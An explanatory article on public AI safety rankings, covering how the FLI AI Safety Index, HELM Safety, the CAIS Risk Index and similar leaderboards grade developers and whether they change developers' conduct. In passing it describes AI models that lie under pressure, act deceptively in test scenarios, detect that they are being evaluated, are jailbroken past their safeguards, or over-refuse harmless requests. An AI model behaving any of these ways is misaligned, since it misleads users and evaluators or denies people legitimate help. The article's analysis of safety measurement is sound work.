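# Public AI safety rankings and the pressure they put on developers

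## What AI safety rankings are and who publishes them

An AI safety ranking is a public table that orders AI companies or AI models by a score for safety or trustworthiness. Universities, nonprofits and commercial testing firms publish these tables. Most of the companies in them build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A publisher does not need a developer's permission to rank it, because anyone can read the policies on a company's website and put questions to most models.

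Some rankings assess companies and others assess models. A *company scorecard* grades a company's policies, disclosures and conduct against a list of *indicators*, each a single item to check, such as whether the company has a whistleblowing policy. A *model leaderboard* ranks models only by their test results. The tester sends every model the same requests and scores the replies.

The same developer can do well on a model leaderboard and badly on a company scorecard. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a company scorecard, credited Alibaba Cloud with better test results than they had expected. They also told it to publish a *safety framework*, which it lacked. Such a framework is a policy on which risks a company tests for and what it does when a model reaches a danger threshold. The two kinds of ranking overlap somewhat, since the reviewers count test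 results among their evidence. But the reviewers grade companies, so Alibaba Cloud gets one overall grade however many models it has, while a leaderboard may list several models from one developer.

### The publishers, in date order

Stanford University's Center for Research on Foundation Models launched the Foundation Model Transparency Index in October 2023, with co-authors at MIT and Princeton. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model, such as GPT-4, on which other companies build products. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2023) scored ten developers on 100 indicators, such as whether the developer discloses its model's size. The format comes from the social sciences, where the United Nations' Human Development Index ranks countries in much the same way.

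Strictly speaking, the Foundation Model Transparency Index ranks companies on openness. According to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), a company that discloses that it does not pay its workers a living wage still earns the point for disclosure. The index belongs with the safety rankings because outsiders can grade only the safety work they can see.

Two smaller company scorecards followed in 2024. On the website AI Lab Watch, the researcher Zach Stein-Perlman graded the leading developers on what they were doing to avert extreme risks from AI. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rated companies on their risk management, meaning how well they identify, analyse and reduce the risks of their own models.

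Stanford's next ranking, HELM Safety, was a November 2024 leaderboard that compared 24 models on five existing tests. Together, the tests cover violence, fraud, discrimination, sexual content, harassment and deception. Until then, developers had mostly picked their own safety tests, which made their results hard to compare. In *HELM Safety*, Kaiyom, Ahmed and colleagues also checked which results developers and test-makers had already reported on the five tests. They found results on three for Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus and none for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

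The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, dates the first edition of its AI Safety Index to November 2024. For that edition, seven outside experts evaluated six companies. The fourth edition, in July 2026, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. Its panel gives US-style letter grades from A to F.

The new rankings since late 2025 have been leaderboards. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit in San Francisco, launched a dashboard with one table for risk and two for capability. Its Risk Index averages six tests on a scale from 0 to 100, where lower is safer. The center's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* lists the tests. Three of them measure how much help a model gives with hazardous virology questions, how easily pressure gets it to lie, and how much harm it causes in text-based adventure games.

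FAR.AI, a research nonprofit founded in Berkeley, opened its AI Security Leaderboard on 29 July 2026 with four models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares the models' resistance to deliberate misuse by estimating what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks.

Two commercial firms complete the list. Artificial Analysis, which also ranks models by general ability, launched its Safety Index on 1 December 2026. The index combines four public tests with one of the firm's own. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) limits the first version to harms that almost everyone condemns, and leaves out matters of judgement such as bias and manipulation. Gray Swan, an AI security company, made its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* public the same month. The tracker contains 78 reports on individual models and 17 tests across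 nine areas of risk. Gray Swan writes the tests itself and keeps the questions private so that they don't end up in the training data for developers' next models.

### The basic terms

Many of these tables use a *composite score*, one number that combines several test results or indicator grades. Suppose Model A scores 90 out of 100 for refusing dangerous requests and 50 for honesty, while Model B scores 70 for both. A plain average ties them at 70. If the publisher counts refusals double, A leads by about 77 to 70.

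The *refusal rate* is the share of harmful requests that a model declines. It is a poor measure by itself because a model that refused everything would rank first, as Artificial Analysis points out. Such a model would show *over-refusal*, which means declining harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. Suppose a tester sends 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless lookalikes, such as a parent's question about which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. One model declines 98 of the harmful requests and 45 of the harmless ones, while another declines 94 and 3. The first has the higher refusal rate, but most people would rather use the second, which is only slightly less safe.

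Publishers handle this trade-off differently. Artificial Analysis includes both figures in its composite score but gives more weight to refusals of harmful requests. Scale Labs' FORTRESS leaderboard ranks models by their tendency to produce harmful content and shows the over-refusal score in parentheses.

A *saturated test* is one that nearly every model passes, so it no longer distinguishes between them. If ten models each refuse between 97 and 99 of 100 harmful requests, two requests separate first place from last, and a second run of the same test could reverse the order. HELM Safety is getting close to saturation. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists HELM Safety scores between 0.90 and 0.98, out of a maximum of 1, for most models from 2024 and 2025.

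*Safeguards* are the measures a developer uses to stop a model from giving dangerous help, such as training it to refuse, filtering its inputs and outputs, and running monitors alongside it. A *jailbreak* is an input that gets the model to give help its safeguards should block. A model might refuse a plain question about nerve agents 100 times out of 100, yet answer in full when someone uses a jailbreak. Its refusal rate on plain questions would still be 100%, and a buyer couldn't learn about the weakness from that figure. A leaderboard that uses only plain requests may well rank the same models differently from one that uses attacks.

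*Construct validity* is the degree to which a score measures what its publisher says it measures. If an "honesty" test consisted of hard history questions, a model that knew more history would rank higher without being any more honest. A score can also be valid for one purpose and misleading for another. The Foundation Model Transparency Index may be a good measure of disclosure, but it would be a bad guide to which company treats its workers well.

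Composite scores make validity harder to judge because readers see one number and have to guess what went into it. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, calls combined safety scores hard to trust and interpret, partly because the tests behind them duplicate one another.

*Rank correlation* is a number from -1 to 1 that says how far two rankings agree on order. The usual version is Spearman's rho. For each model, take the difference *d* between its positions in the two rankings, square it, and add up the squares. With *n* models and no ties,

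ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)).

If one leaderboard orders five models A, B, C, D, E and another orders them B, A, C, E, D, four models differ by one place, so the squared differences add up to 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Identical orders give 1 and exactly reversed orders give −1. When there are few models, a small change in order can change ρ a lot. With four, the number on FAR.AI's table at its launch, one swap between neighbours lowers ρ from 1 to 0.8.

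### Who reads them

Publishers tend to aim their rankings at buyers and governments. Artificial Analysis says it wants to help users and decision-makers choose a model for their purposes. FAR.AI published a minimum standard for safeguards with its leaderboard, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* suggests that public bodies could make the standard a condition of purchase. In 2023, the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act, and Bommasani hoped the Stanford team's scores would show legislators where companies fell short and what the law might require them to disclose.

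The press covers these rankings. The Future of Life Institute lists *The New York Times*, the *Financial Times* and Reuters among the outlets that featured its December 2025 edition, and Stanford CRFM, which produces the transparency index, has a similar list for 2023. A ranking is easy to turn into a headline, such as Whitehead's (2026) *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*.

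Employees' and investors' use of the rankings is harder to observe. Both have reasons to consult them. An engineer with two job offers might turn down the company that got an F, and a fund might take a low grade as a warning of lawsuits. It is unclear how many do.

Developers read the rankings closely, at least those that include them. Bommasani and colleagues notified all ten companies of their scores before publication and gave them a chance to object. All ten responded, and eight contested some of the scores.

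How developers respond to a low ranking is an open question. They might dispute the score and change nothing, or they might improve their safety work generally. They might also turn to *selective optimisation*, which means improving the items a ranking counts without a matching improvement in what it leaves out. For example, a company could get credit for publishing a whistleblowing policy and then ignore the first complaint made under it.

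It is also unclear what the scores measure. A composite score may measure a single quality, safety, or combine several largely unrelated ones.

A model's high ranking may not match how it behaves in use. The public uses a *deployed model*, which includes the product's filters, instructions and tools, but testers do not always test that version. Artificial Analysis, for example, runs open-weight models (those whose files anyone can download) without the safety filters that a product might add. *Evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested, may also change how it behaves. The Center for AI Safety reports that Anthropic's own audit found signs of this awareness in Claude Opus 4.5, which then held first place on the Risk Index.

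## How evidence becomes a grade or a rank

A company scorecard and a model leaderboard can both give each entry a single number, but they produce it differently. For the AI Safety Index, seven experts read files of evidence about each company and assign letter grades. HELM Safety, the Risk Index and the Artificial Analysis Safety Index are averages of test results, but they also depend on judgement, mostly in how the publisher chooses the tests and weights them.

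### The AI Safety Index: companies, indicators and evidence

To choose companies for the summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute started from the 11 April 2026 standings on Arena, a public leaderboard of model capability. It then considered which companies were still investing in new frontier models (the most capable of their time), and made sure to include at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. It also used some discretion. DeepSeek had no model at the top-ten frontier in April, but the institute kept it for one more edition because it was still investing in advanced research. Developers of weaker models don't appear in the index, even if their safety practices are poor.

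The 37 indicators fall into six domains of unequal size:

- Risk Assessment (six indicators) covers a company's tests of its own models and its use of outside testers.
- Current Harms (nine) covers results on public safety tests, user privacy, watermarks on AI output, safety incidents and military use.
- Safety Frameworks (four) covers the quality of the company's published framework.
- Existential Safety (four) covers plans and research for controlling AI systems that match or exceed human abilities.
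- Governance and Accountability (four) covers the company's legal structure and its protection of whistleblowers.
- Information Sharing (ten) covers a wide range of disclosures and public positions, from publishing a model's standing instructions to signing voluntary codes and lobbying on safety laws.

The institute kept 35 indicators from the December 2025 edition and added two to Current Harms, one on major safety incidents and one on military use.

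The institute's staff then collected evidence up to 3 June 2026. Most of it came from the companies, in research papers, policies, blog posts, interviews and system cards (reports on a model's abilities and limits). The staff added test results from outside groups, as well as news stories, since journalists sometimes uncover practices that companies don't disclose.

They also sent each company a 35-question survey on matters that are hard to learn about from public documents, such as how whistleblowing policies work and whether outside testers have financial ties to the company. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered, while Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Answering the survey is one of the ten Information Sharing indicators, so a company that doesn't answer loses credit there and misses a chance to supply evidence for other domains.

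The staff sorted all this into grading sheets, one set per domain, with the evidence on each company listed under each indicator. The sheets also summarise the relevant Chinese regulation, because Chinese companies work under binding national rules and a reviewer used to American practice might otherwise assume that a company without voluntary policies has no safety measures. For the same reason, the sheets list relevant parts of the EU's code of practice and of state laws in California, New York and Illinois. Reviewers can use these as reference points, but the institute does not tie grades to them.

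### Seven reviewers and their letters

The reviewers are volunteers from universities and nonprofits. They include Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and Robert Trager, who directs an AI governance programme at Oxford. The institute says it chose them for their expertise and for having no conflicts of interest.

Each reviewer grades only the domains they know, giving each company one letter per domain. Reviewers don't score individual indicators or use fixed weights, so one can base the Governance grade on a whistleblowing scandal while another gives more weight to the company's legal structure. They grade against absolute standards, so in principle all nine companies could get an A.

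The published comments give some idea of how reviewers turn evidence into grades. Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral have no safety framework. DeepSeek and Mistral got an F for Safety Frameworks, but Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D-, partly because reviewers gave them credit for having dedicated safety teams. xAI has published a framework and got a D, one step above Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. Reviewers found that nobody at xAI has defined authority to act on the framework.

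In Current Harms, reviewers had to weigh test results against real-world events. xAI got an F after reports that people had used its chatbot, Grok, to make sexual images of real people, including minors. Meta got a D-, and one reviewer cited a $375 million jury finding over children's safety. Alibaba Cloud got a C-, largely because of its test results.

The panel disagreed about how to interpret missing evidence. Some reviewers found little to evaluate on whistleblowing at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others observed that nobody had reported any retaliation there. All three companies got an F for Governance and Accountability, so an F in this index can mean either that reviewers found bad practice or that they found almost no evidence.

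### From letters to an overall score

The institute converts each reviewer's letter grade to a number on the scale American universities use, where an A is 4.0, a B is 3.0 and an F is 0. A plus adds 0.3 and a minus subtracts 0.3. The institute then averages the reviewers' numbers in each domain, and averages the six domain scores to get the overall score.

Each domain therefore counts for one sixth of the overall score, however many indicators it has. If a reviewer weighted the indicators within each domain equally, each of the four Existential Safety indicators would count for about 4.2% of the overall score, and each of the ten Information Sharing indicators for about 1.7%.

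The table shows the Future of Life Institute's grades and scores for summer 2026. The "Average of letters" column, added here, is the average of the six published domain letters after converting them back into numbers.

| Company | Risk Assessment | Current Harms | Safety Frameworks | Existential Safety | Governance | Information Sharing | Average of letters | Published score | Overall grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
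| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ | 2.55 | 2.66 | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- | 2.10 | 2.28 | C |
| Google DeepMind | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- | 1.95 | 2.01 | C |
| Meta | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ | 1.05 | 1.32 | D+ |
| Z.ai | F | C- | D- | F | F | D | 0.57 | 0.88 | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D | 0.68 | 0.87 | D- |
| xAI | D- | F | D | F | F | D | 0.45 | 0.65 | F |
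| DeepSeek | F | D- | F | F | F | D- | 0.23 | 0.47 | F |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | D- | 0.12 | 0.33 | F |

Anthropic's six letter grades convert to 2.3, 2.7, 2.7, 1.3, 3.0 and 3.3, which average 2.55, but its published score is 2.66. The difference comes from rounding, because each letter covers a range of scores and the institute averages the domain scores rather than the letters.

The institute appears to round scores down to a letter grade. Anthropic's 2.66 is much closer to a B- (2.7) than to a C+ (2.3), but its grade is a C+. xAI's 0.65 is just short of a D- (0.7), and its grade is an F. All nine overall grades fit this rule. Each published score is also higher than the average of the company's letter grades, which is consistent with rounding down. Rounding to the nearest letter would not produce the table, because Z.ai's letter grades would then allow an overall score of at most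 about 0.82, and its published score is 0.88.

If the institute does round down, a C+ can be anything from 2.3 to just under 2.7, and Anthropic's six letter grades are consistent with any overall score from 2.55 to just under 2.90. An F covers the widest range, from 0 to just under 0.7, so two companies with an F in the same domain can be almost 0.7 points apart, which is the gap between a C and a B-.

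This matters most when companies' overall scores are close. Z.ai ranks above Alibaba Cloud, by 0.88 to 0.87, although the letters alone would put Alibaba Cloud ahead because it has the same grade in five domains and a better one in the sixth. Z.ai's scores must therefore be higher within the ranges the letters cover.

One reviewer could also reverse a gap of 0.01. If four reviewers grade a domain and one of them raises a company from a C- to a C, the domain score goes up by 0.075 and the overall score by 0.0125. The next smallest gap in the table is DeepSeek's lead of 0.14 over Mistral, which would take about a dozen such changes to close. The broad order therefore looks fairly stable, but the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check how far the reviewers agreed.

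Letter grades can also make a small change look bigger than it is. OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 in the Future of Life Institute's December 2025 edition to 2.28 in the next edition, in July, and its grade fell from a C+ to a C. The July report lists the new grade as a C in the table but a C+ in the text next to it.

### The limits the institute states

The Future of Life Institute cannot check most of what companies tell it. It assumes that official reports are truthful and calls this a significant limitation. It also finds it hard to distinguish a company that does little safety work from one that does the work but says little about it. Its index omits some important practices, such as spending on security to prevent model theft, because companies almost never disclose them.

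The institute thinks the Current Harms domain probably understates real harm. Test results and documented incidents leave out many harms that are hard to count or attribute to one company, such as the effects of chatbots on education or on users' independence of thought. One reviewer wrote that the domain was "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". The institute suggests treating good test results as a minimum.

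The index also acknowledges that its focus on documents may undervalue safety culture, that reviewers' backgrounds shape their grades, and that letting experts choose their own weights makes the grading less consistent. Fixed weights would make the index easier to reproduce, but the institute would have to decide in advance how much, say, a company's whistleblowing policy matters compared with how the company has treated whistleblowers.

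### HELM Safety: five tests and two model judges

Kaiyom and colleagues took their list of harms from earlier work on developers' acceptable use policies, which set out what customers may not do with a model. They then picked five tests to cover those harms. They had many to choose from. A survey they cite found 102 safety benchmarks published since 2018, though only 12 were being used to evaluate leading models by March 2024.

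| Test | Size | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| BBQ | 58,492 questions | Multiple-choice questions that show whether a model relies on social stereotypes |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 requests | Blunt requests that almost anyone would consider harmful |
| HarmBench | 321 requests | Harmful requests involving deception, fraud, violence and harassment |
| AnthropicRedTeam | 38,961 attacks | Attempts to draw harmful replies out of a model, some written with a model's help |
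| XSTest | 450 requests | Harmful requests mixed with harmless ones that resemble them |

BBQ is easy to mark because it is multiple choice. A question might describe an old man and a young man, give no hint about either one's memory, and ask which is forgetful. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell.

The other four tests produce free text, with too many replies for people to read, so two language models judge them. Both models rate how harmful each reply is, and for XSTest also how helpful it is, and HELM Safety averages their ratings. Stanford AIMS Lab's *SimpleSafetyTests*, a catalogue page on that test, describes a scale from 0 for the worst reply to 1 for the best. If one judge gives a reply 1 and the other gives it 0.5, the reply scores 0.75.

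HELM Safety calculates its final score as a normalised mean, putting all five test results on the same scale from 0 to 1 and averaging them. Each test counts for a fifth of the score regardless of its size, so one reply on SimpleSafetyTests, which has 100 requests, can move the final score by 0.002, while one reply on the larger XSTest can move it by less than 0.0005.

An average like this can hide a large weakness. Suppose a model scores 0.95 on BBQ, 1.00 on SimpleSafetyTests, 0.90 on HarmBench, 0.98 on AnthropicRedTeam and 0.97 on XSTest. Its final score is 0.96. A second model with the same results except for 0.60 on HarmBench gets 0.90. The second model falls four times as far short of a perfect HarmBench score, but both final scores are within the 0.90 to 0.98 range where most recent models score.

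The choice of tests also weights some harms more than others. Violence comes up in four of the five tests and discrimination in three, while fraud, harassment, deception and sexual content come up in two each. This weighting seems unintended, and results from using tests that other people had designed for other purposes.

HELM Safety penalises a model that refuses everything. Such a model would get full marks on SimpleSafetyTests, HarmBench and AnthropicRedTeam, but nothing on BBQ, where it has to pick an answer. It would get about half marks on XSTest, which pairs harmless prompts with unsafe lookalikes, according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *XSTest*. Its average across the five tests would be about 0.7, well below what real models score.

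A model's score depends on how a leaderboard runs a test as well as on which test it runs. Kaiyom and colleagues chose HarmBench to measure how well jailbreaks work. But according to Stanford AIMS Lab's *HarmBench*, version 1.17.0 of the leaderboard puts each request to the model directly, whereas the original HarmBench evaluation wraps the requests in 16 kinds of attack. The leaderboard also uses its own judge. A high HarmBench score on that version is evidence that a model refuses when someone asks plainly, but it is little evidence of how the model would respond to a jailbreak. Kaiyom and colleagues describe SimpleSafetyTests as only a rough "lower-bound".

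### The Risk Index: six tests and a plain average

The Center for AI Safety runs all the tests for its Risk Index itself, so every model faces the same questions under the same conditions. Besides the tests of virology help, lying under pressure and harmful acts in adventure games, the index includes three others:

- Agent Red Teaming measures how well a model resists jailbreaks.
- Machiavelli measures whether a model plans deception or exploits others in text-based scenarios.
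- A test built on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, measures overconfidence. If a model says it is 90% sure of its answers and gets 40% of them right, it is overconfident by 50 points.

The index is the plain average of the six results, and lower scores are better, unlike in HELM Safety. Claude Opus 4.5 ranked first at launch with 33.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which led both the dashboard's capability tables, ranked ninth.

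Because the six tests are weighted equally, overconfidence on exam questions counts as much as resistance to jailbreaks. A model that failed the jailbreak test every time, scoring 100, but got a perfect 0 on the other five tests would average 16.7, half the score of the model in first place. Real models don't have such lopsided results, but a buyer worried about misuse would still do better to check the jailbreak result than the average.

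Two models with the same Risk Index can also be risky in different ways. One might give too much help to a would-be poisoner, which matters only when a user is malicious. The other might tell users what they want to hear, which can affect anyone who asks it for advice.

A first-place rank also means only that a model is safer than the others in the ranking. The center calls Claude Opus 4.5 the "safest frontier model", though a model can earn that label while scoring far from 0. According to the center, Anthropic's own audit found Opus 4.5 safer than the company's earlier models but still somewhat vulnerable to certain jailbreaks.

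### The Artificial Analysis Safety Index: refusals against helpfulness

Artificial Analysis bases its score on how often a model refuses harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones. The firm compares requests about the same type of harm, so a model can't make up for refusing ordinary security questions by answering questions about cooking.

The requests come from five tests: FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety, OR-Bench and the firm's own AA-Safety-Adversarial, which checks whether a model still refuses when a user tries common tricks. Some of these tests suit the two-rate design particularly well. Each of the 500 dangerous requests in FORTRESS, for example, has a harmless counterpart.

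The firm combines the two rates in what it calls a "refusal-weighted mean", giving more weight to refusals because the harms are so serious. If this is an ordinary weighted average, the score is

S = wR + (1 − w)C,

where *R* is the refusal rate on harmful requests, *C* is the share of harmless requests answered, and *w* is the weight on refusals. Favouring refusals means that *w* is more than one half.

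A model that refuses everything has an *R* of 100 and a *C* of 0, so its score is 100*w*, which is 67 if refusals count double and 75 if they count triple. It can't outrank a good model, but it may well outrank a mediocre one. For example, a model that refuses 60% of harmful requests and answers 98% of harmless ones beats the model that refuses everything by 73 to 67 if refusals count double, but loses to it by 70 to 75 if they count triple.

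The ranking also depends on the type of mean. A harmonic mean, another common way to combine two rates, is 0 whenever either rate is 0, so the model that refuses everything would come last however the two rates were weighted.

For more realistic models, the weight often doesn't change the order. In the earlier example of over-refusal, one model declined 98 of 100 harmful requests and 45 of 100 harmless ones, and the other declined 94 and 3. If refusing harmful requests counts twice as much as answering harmless ones, the models score about 84 and 95. The more cautious model would rank higher only if refusing harmful requests had more than 91% of the weight.

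Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services and runs open-weight models itself without safety filters, reasoning that a motivated attacker would use each kind this way. That is a fair account of the attacker's options, but it means only closed models can get credit for their developers' filters. A company that runs an open-weight model behind good filters may offer a safer product than the model's rank suggests.

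The index's narrow scope reflects a list of risks that the firm drew up with Nvidia and Microsoft, with support from Gray Swan and more than 20 other organisations. Those partners helped identify the most concerning harms. The harms marked as current include hacking, self-harm, child safety and weapons of mass destruction. The firm has left other topics for later versions, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and privacy.

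This makes it hard to compare a model's place in the Artificial Analysis table with its place on the Risk Index, where two of the six tests are about lying or deception. If a developer trained its model to be more honest and changed nothing else, the model should move up the Risk Index but keep its place in the table, so the two rankings can differ even when neither publisher has made a mistake.

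### Rankings inside other rankings

These rankings are not fully independent of one another. The Future of Life Institute explains that four of the nine Current Harms indicators in its AI Safety Index are results from other people's tests. Two come from Stanford leaderboards, HELM Safety and HELM AIR-Bench, the latter based on government regulations and company policies. The other two come from the Center for AI Safety's tests and TrustLLM, which assesses several aspects of trustworthiness.

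If reviewers weighted the nine indicators equally, these four would make up 44% of the Current Harms grade and about 7% of a company's overall score. In practice, their influence depends on the reviewer. The institute calls test performance the clearest dividing line in the domain, which suggests reviewers paid attention to it. But xAI's F and Meta's D- show they also gave real weight to incidents.

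For the Safety Frameworks domain, the institute uses the indicators that SaferAI developed for its own company ratings. SaferAI also supplied the evidence behind those ratings, but the seven reviewers did their own scoring. For the Existential Safety domain, Zach Stein-Perlman's site AI Lab Watch contributed its record of companies' safety research, and the institute's staff added newer papers and companies that the site doesn't cover.

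Even the list of companies starts from an outside ranking, Arena. Like HELM Safety, the Artificial Analysis leaderboard borrows tests. It uses FORTRESS, which is also the basis of Scale Labs' leaderboard.

Rankers have good reasons to reuse others' work. A nonprofit with a small staff can't repeat every test, and SaferAI has probably thought harder than most people about what belongs in a safety framework. Reuse also makes it easier for a company to see what several rankers expect of it.

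Agreement between rankings is weaker evidence when one ranking draws on another's work. Anthropic was first in the AI Safety Index in July 2026, and one of its models was first on the Risk Index when that launched. The two results are not independent, because the institute's reviewers saw the center's tests as part of their evidence. The same is true when SaferAI and the institute both mark a company down for its framework. If SaferAI has left out something important or misread a company's policy, the institute's reviewers may well repeat the error.

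The institute's reviewers also receive results from weak tests. HELM Safety takes up one of the nine places in Current Harms, but it is close to saturation, so its scores don't help reviewers much in judging which of the leading companies has the safer model.

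## The view that public rankings push developers to improve safety

Most publishers of safety rankings hope to change how developers behave as well as inform readers. They argue that developers now have reason to put speed ahead of safety. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, told Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, that even well-meaning companies have an incentive to "always rush out new products before the competitor does". A company that spends time on safety gives rivals a chance to launch first. Customers notice when a product is late, but they can't easily see safety work, so a company gets little credit for doing more of it.

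Tegmark would prefer regulation by an equivalent of the US Food and Drug Administration, which companies would have to satisfy before selling a model. In the meantime, a nonprofit can publish something like the AI Safety Index. In the Future of Life Institute's press release for the index's first edition, Tegmark said the aim was to "give the public a clear picture of where these AI labs stand".

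FAR.AI wants to use competition. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* expresses the hope that public comparisons will "turn security into a race worth winning". Artificial Analysis aims more modestly to "set a baseline for the industry to build on".

### From publication to changed conduct

The mechanism these publishers have in mind has four steps:

1. A hidden quality becomes comparable. Developers have usually described their safeguards by comparing a new model with its predecessor, as FAR.AI points out. A buyer who reads that a company's fifth model is harder to misuse than its fourth learns nothing about how it compares with a rival's.
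2. An audience that matters to the developer sees the comparison and cares about it.
3. The developer expects to lose something from a low rank or gain something from a high one, such as a contract or a good recruit.
4. The developer decides that improving would cost less than staying where it is, and changes its practices.

A ranking has no effect through this chain if any step fails. Even when every step works, the sales a developer expects to lose limit how much it will spend to improve its rank. Suppose a developer sells $500 million of services a year to other companies and expects last place to cost it 2% of those sales, or $10 million. To avoid last place, a $1 million whistleblowing system would be worth paying for, but a three-month delay for extra testing that costs $100 million would not.

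On this view, developers respond to the loss they expect. Whether a company improves safety therefore depends on whether it believes its customers study safety rankings, even if that belief is wrong. Finding that few customers had ever switched wouldn't refute the view, as long as developers were worried that they might.

### Who might be watching

Corporate buyers have the most direct influence on developers, and Microsoft gives them a safety ranking. *Start your Trustworthy AI Development with Safety Leaderboards in Azure AI Foundry* (Liu, 2025) announced a leaderboard in the service where Microsoft's cloud customers choose models. The leaderboard uses HarmBench to rank models by how often they produce harmful content. A second chart plots safety against quality, so customers can look for the safest model at a given level of quality or the highest-quality model that meets a minimum safety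 level.

PYMNTS's *Microsoft Plans to Rank AI Models by Safety*, drawing on a *Financial Times* report, says that Microsoft's safety leaderboard is expected to influence which models customers choose. This is good evidence that a large seller of AI models thinks its customers care about safety, but weaker evidence about what they buy. Liu warns customers that no single open test covers every aspect of safety, and that most available tests have problems such as saturation.

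Some buyers may use a ranking mainly to decide what to ask vendors. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026), written for people who buy business technology, calls the index more useful for judging a vendor's governance than for comparing products. The article advises procurement teams to request current test results, incident-response procedures and an explanation of any major change to a vendor's safety commitments. If a developer has to answer those questions before every large sale, it has a reason to prepare good answers, even if no customer mentions its grade.

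A government can go further than a private buyer by setting the same requirement for every bidder. FAR.AI offers its Minimal Standard for Safeguards for this purpose, but doesn't name a government that has adopted it.

Legislators can also put pressure on developers, since a company may adopt a practice early if it expects the law to require it. According to her office, US Senator Katie Britt and three colleagues from both parties wrote a letter arguing for disclosures that would let "third-party evaluators" assess a model's risks and help governments and consumers make better decisions. The letter supports disclosing the information that rankings depend on, which is a smaller step than writing a rank into law.

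The press is the easiest audience to observe. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported the July index like a league table, with Meta up from sixth place to fourth, xAI down from fourth to seventh, and three companies failing. Coverage can also focus on low-ranked companies. The headline of Kulp's December 2025 article named Meta, DeepSeek and xAI as having some of the worst grades possible, and *Fortune* illustrated it with a photograph of Mark Zuckerberg, although the index covered eight companies and two of them ranked below Meta. Executives presumably dislike this attention, but how much it hurts them depends on who else reads the coverage.

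The argument that rankings put pressure on developers through staff and recruits rests mostly on inference from other industries. *Can Ratings Have Indirect Effects?* (Sharkey and Bromley, 2015) includes employees among the groups that a poor environmental rating might influence. A poor safety grade could plausibly influence some AI researchers in the same way, particularly those who could easily get a job at a higher-ranked company.

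Investors do press AI companies about risk, but the documented cases don't depend on safety rankings. One shareholder resolution, recorded in PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, would give an Alphabet board committee formal oversight of AI. It cites Microsoft, eBay, Cisco and Comcast as companies that already have something similar, but it doesn't cite a ranking. Fortune (2026) reported that the world's largest sovereign wealth fund was backing a different proposal at Alphabet, about the risk that governments would use Alphabet's products for surveillance and censorship. Investors expected that proposal to fail but hoped the pressure would lead to a review anyway.

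Companies often resist such proposals. Insurance Journal's *Shareholders Press Big Tech Over AI Energy Use and Climate Goals* (2026) describes shareholders asking Amazon, Alphabet and Meta to explain how they will meet their climate commitments as AI uses more energy. All three companies recommended voting against the proposals. Most of these campaigns can't reach developers whose shares don't trade publicly.

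If developers expected to gain from a high rank, they would presumably advertise it in launch posts, system cards and sales material. Marketing based on a general reputation for safety is easier to find than marketing based on a particular rank. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says Anthropic used a "veneer of safety" to market itself and is now dropping it. This criticism implies that Anthropic once thought safety would attract customers. A company that believes this should value a first place from an outside body, because customers have less reason to trust the company's own claims.

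### Evidence from environmental ratings

The best evidence that ratings can change companies comes from research on pollution. *How firms respond to being rated* (Chatterji and Toffel, 2010) examines several hundred companies and the environmental ratings they received from KLD Research & Analytics, which advised socially conscious investors.

The effects of a rating are hard to prove because the companies a rater chooses may already differ from the rest. Chatterji and Toffel addressed this problem by using KLD's decision to expand its coverage. The newly rated companies had not caused the expansion, so a difference between them and companies that were still unrated is more likely to be an effect of the ratings.

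According to Sharkey and Bromley's summary of the result, newly rated companies with poor ratings tended to cut their toxic emissions more than unrated companies or companies with better ratings. Better paperwork is unlikely to explain this, because the study measured emissions rather than the next year's rating.

Chatterji and Toffel expected the strongest response from companies with poor ratings, especially if they could improve cheaply or had more to gain from improving. AI developers clearly have poor ratings, since no company has scored above a C+ in the last two editions of the AI Safety Index.

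AI safety rankings only partly meet the condition about cost. Many polluters had easy ways to improve. Sharkey and Bromley describe an electrical equipment firm that reduced copper emissions by cutting its margin of error in trimming wire from 10% to 7%. The Future of Life Institute tries to offer AI companies similar options by listing ways each could raise its future scores "with relatively modest effort". Some are cheap, such as setting up and publicising a whistleblowing policy, which it recommends to Z.ai.

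The institute also asks OpenAI to end its leaders' power to override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and asks Anthropic to reverse its retreat from earlier commitments to pause. Either change could cost the company far more than a whistleblowing policy, because it would limit what the company could do when a competitor was about to overtake it.

It is least clear whether AI developers have much to gain from ranking well. Investors used KLD's ratings to choose shares. AI safety rankings have several possible audiences, but there is little evidence so far that any of them rewards a high rank with money.

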